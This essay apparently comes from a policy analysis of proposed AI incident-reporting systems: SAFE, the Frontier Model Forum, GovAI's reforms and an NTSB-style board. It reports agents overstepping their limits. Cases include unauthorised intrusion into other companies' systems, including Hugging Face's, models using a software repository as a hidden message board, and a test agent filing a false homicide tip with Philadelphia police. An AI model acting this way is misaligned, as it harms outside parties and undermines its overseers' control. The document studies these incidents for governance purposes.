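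### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, has proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft proposal, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures, and publish safeguards that other organisations could copy.

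Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes what members would have to report. The duty would apply if a member's AI system:

- entered or exploited someone else's system without authorisation;
- breached confidential information; or
- kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that the activity was unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near misses and preserve evidence such as the agent's instructions and a record of its actions. An operator would have to report an incident even if the agent caused it because it believed it was in a simulation.

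A member would warn the affected organisation as soon as possible and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data. The confidential report to SAFE would be due within four business days, a preliminary public report within 30 days, and an update on repairs within 90 days. The public report would be "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", which a company could cite after almost any serious incident.

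The draft calls for independent governance, with no single company in control of the findings. Government agencies could join as "non-controlling observers". It matters which agencies join and whether they could read members' raw reports. If the FTC were an observer with full access, a developer reporting to SAFE would also be reporting to an enforcer.

SAFE has no safe harbour. Wei and Heim note that companies may fear legal or competitive consequences even when a system exists only for learning. A newsletter from the software company TinyFish, *flight recorders without immunity*, quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights" and argues that a plaintiff's lawyer could therefore demand the logs that members preserve for SAFE. PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police* describes an incident that would test this arrangement.

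Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", and the alliance expects companies to take part because the security industry is used to sharing information about threats. But companies mostly share information about attacks by outsiders, in which they are the victims. A company that reports that its own AI agent broke into somebody else's network may face legal action.

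OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the best-known incidents, were not members of the alliance in August. In early September the alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments. SAFE does not appear to have started taking reports since.

### Two aviation systems in one

SAFE's backers present NASA's reporting system as their model. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that an agent's harness, the software that lets it use other programs, is like a flight recorder that experts could examine after an accident.

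NASA leaves accident investigations and flight recorders to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). SAFE would combine the two agencies' jobs without the legal arrangements that support either. An industry group can write a confidentiality agreement for its members, but that agreement cannot bind regulators or courts.

There is still a case for starting these bodies without new laws. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that existing systems for disclosing software flaws do not suit AI agents, because there may be no flaw to patch. He expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, since an agent's failed attempt to cross a boundary rarely makes the news. Members could share many such cases at little legal risk because nobody was harmed.

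### Sharing among developers

The largest developers already have a separate channel through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that signed its information-sharing agreement, according to Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on risks from AI. The agreement covers flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, unauthorised attempts to access models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

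The information goes to other companies, and the agreement gives nobody the power to punish. The Future of Life Institute found the details of how companies used the agreement unclear. The Forum writes in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that managing these risks requires getting timely, actionable information to the right people. An agreement among developers may not get that information to a hospital or police force that an agent has affected.

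SAFE and the Forum also have different members. The alliance behind SAFE includes Hugging Face and several security firms, while the Forum includes OpenAI and Anthropic. After a breach like the one at Hugging Face, neither body would include both the victim and the developer unless one of them joined the other's body.

Developers can also publish incidents themselves. OpenAI has adopted a framework that lets any employee flag misaligned behaviour and ask the company to disclose it, although technical staff decide whether to do so (ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). Alongside the framework, it published six cases, including one in which models used a software repository as a message board. OpenAI warned that the cases did not show how often such behaviour occurred. A collector that received every qualifying incident could give a better idea of the frequency, provided companies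 recognised and reported the incidents.

### GovAI's changes to required reporting

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, would change the existing state and European laws instead. Its September 2026 paper *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by Zaheed Kara, recommends requiring companies to report near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use of a model. Such a rule could have covered the Hugging Face breach, which California officials said did not meet the state's reporting threshold.

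GovAI reports that OpenAI notified European authorities about the breach. But European rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Kara wants both, along with plans for fixing each failure and checks that developers carry them out.

The proposals would change existing systems, so reports would presumably still go to bodies such as California's Office of Emergency Services and the European AI Office. A developer could then report the same near miss to an emergency agency in California and to an office that serves the enforcer in Europe. Governments would presumably pay for the collection, though developers would have to pay to keep records and prepare reports.

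GovAI's recommendations on evidence would make a duty to report near misses easier to enforce. Kara would specify what data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to identify whose agent took an action. Inspectors could then check the preserved logs, though preserving them does not by itself uncover anything.

Suppose a developer faces a $1 million penalty for hiding a near miss, and officials have a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Hiding it costs the developer $10,000 on average. If officials sampled preserved logs and raised that chance to 20 per cent, the average cost would rise to $200,000. A safe harbour that reduced the penalty for a reported failure to $150,000 would make reporting cheaper than hiding only if officials also sampled the logs.

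Kara proposes piloting safe harbours before adopting them more widely. A pilot would be useful because researchers studying self-reporting usually cannot count the incidents that firms don't report. During the pilot, officials could compare the reports they received with incidents found in a sample of logs. However, there are only a few large developers, so a change of management at one could affect the result as much as the safe harbour.

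### What other industries chose

Wei and Heim studied nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, medicines, cybersecurity, dams, railways, workplace safety and healthcare. Regulators usually ran mandatory reporting systems, while bodies without regulatory powers usually ran non-punitive systems meant for learning.

As evidence for the regulators' approach, Wei and Heim cite laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. These laws reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1 per cent, possibly because companies took more care with people's data. An agency that can prosecute may therefore reduce harm even if the reports it collects are less candid. But victims of identity theft often discover the harm themselves, so this evidence is weaker for near misses.

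The same research shows how companies can use a narrow definition to avoid reporting. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1 per cent fewer complaints about data breaches. California requires developers to report most kinds of AI incident only if they have caused harm, which could similarly leave out useful information.

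Another reason Wei and Heim give for choosing a collector without regulatory powers is that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could damage their own reputations. For example, an agency that had tested a model before its release might not want to learn that it had missed a dangerous behaviour.

Companies may not take part even if an independent body collects the reports. NASA also collects the railway close-call reports, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies had joined that system, and some left because they thought it ineffective. The system may cover a larger share of workers than of companies, since large railways employ many more people than small ones. Still, SAFE could also struggle with participation, since it would need companies to join but would not offer them legal protection.

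### Reports from outside the company

In 2024, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposed a reporting system that would combine required, voluntary and citizen reports. Wei and Heim describe its structure as federated, with governments, companies and non-profits using one reporting standard. A legislature could set different rules for each type of report, letting a regulator penalise a company for failing to report a serious injury while protecting an engineer's voluntary report of a near miss.

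A shared standard would make it easier to match different accounts of the same incident. Aviation benefits from having several sources for its records of collisions with birds and other wildlife. Researchers estimated that the FAA's systems recorded 91 per cent of such collisions with commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one channel, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of all reports and added information to another 7 per cent.

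A public website alone would probably miss many problems. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81 per cent of consumers who reported a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, while only 10 per cent told a government agency. Companies that sell AI products would therefore need to pass serious complaints to the reporting body.

People may also not know which agency to contact. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes many kinds of reports and sends each one to the right federal agency. A similar service would work well for a member of the public who had found damage caused by an AI agent. A developer's confidential account should go through it only if the developer knows that an enforcement agency may see it.

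### An accident investigator for AI

GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The NTSB is the obvious model. Wei and Heim note that it lets outside experts and the companies involved take part in its inquiries. Companies have a reason to take part because they gain access to information about what happened.

A similar board for AI could have brought OpenAI's engineers together with Hugging Face's to reconstruct the July breach. Unlike the investigators OpenAI let in, a board with legal powers could demand the records and choose its own questions. It could publish the cause and recommend changes, and leave regulators and prosecutors to decide whether to bring a case.

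An AI investigator would depend more on the company for evidence than an air crash investigator does. Wreckage is usually in plain view, but an agent's logs are on the developer's computers, where routine deletion could remove them before anyone asks for them. The board would need a preservation rule like the one Kara proposes. It would also need employee tips or mandatory reports to learn about serious failures that harmed no one outside the company.

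Even if the law kept the board's conclusions out of lawsuits, as it does for the NTSB's, plaintiffs could still seek the original logs. Developers might therefore accept an investigation but resist requests for a candid internal analysis.

The experience of Canada's transport investigators suggests that the board would also need someone to follow up on its recommendations. GovAI's proposal would require developers to produce a repair plan, which officials would check. If a developer refused to make an urgent repair, someone outside the investigation would have to order it.

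### Who would pay

The FAA funds NASA's reporting system, and a public accident board would probably depend on government money too. The Linux Foundation's announcement includes no budget for SAFE. If companies funded SAFE, it would have to criticise some of its own funders. Small fees from many members would make it less dependent on any one developer, but might not pay for the specialists needed to analyse complex incidents.

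*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, recommends that developers pay a deposit before joining a voluntary reporting framework and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. For example, a company might pay $10 million and recover $2 million a year for five years. The company would therefore have a financial reason to keep reporting even if no law required it.

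But someone would have to decide whether a company had acted in good faith. If the body collecting the reports decided this, it could effectively fine the companies whose trust it needed. A separate body could hold the money, but it would need some access to the reports to judge their honesty. For reporting required by regulation, the same proposal recommends government resources and legal protection for participating developers.

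| Proposal | Who would collect | Who would pay | Who would see raw reports | What would become public | Who could punish | Protection for reporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | A neutral industry exchange | No budget announced | SAFE; government observers' access is unclear | Preliminary reports, where appropriate, and recommended safeguards | Existing regulators and courts | Confidentiality, but no safe harbour |
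| Frontier Model Forum | Participating developers, through the Forum | Member companies | Participating companies | No public incident reports required by the agreement | Existing regulators and courts | The members' agreement |
| GovAI's changes | Presumably the existing public collectors | Presumably governments | The collector and independent investigators | Lessons shared across the industry | Existing enforcers | Trial safe harbours |
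| A board modelled on the NTSB | An independent public investigator | Presumably government | The board's investigators | Findings and recommendations | Other agencies | Limits on using the board's reports in lawsuits |

### One police tip, three collectors

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The Bulgarian newspaper *24 Chasa*, drawing on the police account, reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and met them the next day. Anthropic published its report on 9 October.

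This happened because Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out sample tasks on random web pages, with a list of forbidden actions, such as logging in or buying things, that according to PhillyVoice did not mention submitting forms. Other developers could use that detail immediately to check their own tests.

None of the three collectors would have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic noticed the tip, because a company cannot report what it has not found. If the law had required Anthropic to report to a public collector within 72 hours of noticing the tip, the report would have been due on 1 October, whether or not the collector could prosecute.

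An attorney general who collected the information could demand the test records, interview staff and go to court if he thought Anthropic had broken the law. Anthropic's lawyers might therefore remove the explanation about the incomplete list, because it could look like an admission of carelessness. The attorney general could still learn it by demanding the instructions, but other developers might not learn it until he published a warning or finished his case.

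A separate public collector could receive the same report under a rule that barred other agencies from using it, or anything derived from it, to penalise Anthropic. The collector's engineers could ask why the list was incomplete and warn other developers within days, without naming the company. They could not order Anthropic to change its tests unless the law gave them that power. The attorney general could still bring a case using the tip in the police's own records, but would have to identify Anthropic without the confidential report.

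Anthropic would first have to join SAFE. It might then argue that the tip did not qualify, because anyone could use the police form and the model had not broken into anything. If the tip did qualify, and the deadlines ran from discovery, SAFE would receive a confidential report by 2 October and the public might see a preliminary one by 28 October. SAFE could recommend a better list of forbidden actions but could not make Anthropic adopt it. The attorney general could still demand the original records.

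| Collector | When it would receive the report | What other developers would learn | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | By 1 October | Possibly little until he issued a warning or finished a case | The attorney general could investigate and sue |
| Separate public collector | By 1 October | The cause, in a warning that left out Anthropic's name | The collector could advise; enforcers would need independent evidence |
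| SAFE | By 2 October, if Anthropic joined and the tip qualified | The cause, through SAFE's advice or a public report by 28 October | Members could make changes; enforcers would keep their existing powers |

The police could learn of the tip at the same time in all three cases if the rules required Anthropic to tell them directly. SAFE's draft calls for notice as soon as possible, which would probably have meant before 7 October. A legislature could add the same duty to the rules for either public collector.

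Anthropic's conduct complicates the case for a protected collector. It published its report while the FTC was investigating the industry, and without a promise of immunity. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), it said it had briefed the White House about the cases involving government websites and notified each agency. It withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Fear of enforcement did not keep this incident secret, though Anthropic had less to lose than it would after a serious injury.

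### How far the aviation comparison holds

De-identification works less well for developers than for pilots, because few companies build the most advanced models. SAFE's broader membership would help with incidents that could happen at any company using agents. For a failure in an unreleased model, the collector would have to know the developer's identity and protect it through rules on who could use the report. Wei and Heim found that most mandatory reporting systems for companies were open or confidential rather than anonymous.

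A pilot can protect her licence by reporting, but a developer that reports to SAFE may expose itself to lawsuits. Developers' employees could be allowed to report separately, but unions help to run the FAA's programme for airline employees, and Wei and Heim note that AI companies have almost no unions. An engineer who reported would need legal protection from her employer as well as from the government.

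Industry bodies face a further problem because their members compete, and a full account of a failure could show rivals how a developer trains or tests its models. The Open Secure AI Alliance also argues that open models are essential to secure AI, so a company selling closed models might not trust it with such information. SAFE's planned neutral governance is meant to address that concern. SAFE could also have its own staff read the reports and send members only the lessons. American nuclear companies share lessons in a similar way, but an accident at one plant threatens them all. AI developers may also suffer from each other's accidents, though a rival's failure could bring them customers.

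Confidential reporting for learning can also be too slow to protect outsiders. By the time a pilot reports having flown at the wrong altitude, the immediate danger may already be over, but a company whose password an AI agent has stolen may still be at risk and need to change it at once. OpenAI apologised in Australia for unauthorised access and for taking too long to notify those affected, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026).

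The Australian government plans to require companies to report incidents involving rogue agents to both the affected organisation and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. It hoped to introduce the legislation before the end of 2026. Direct notice would let the victim protect itself without waiting for an agency to analyse the cause. It would also make incidents harder to keep secret, since a victim might tell the public or sue. For example, the Philadelphia police announced the false tip the same day Anthropic published its report, even though Anthropic had not named them.
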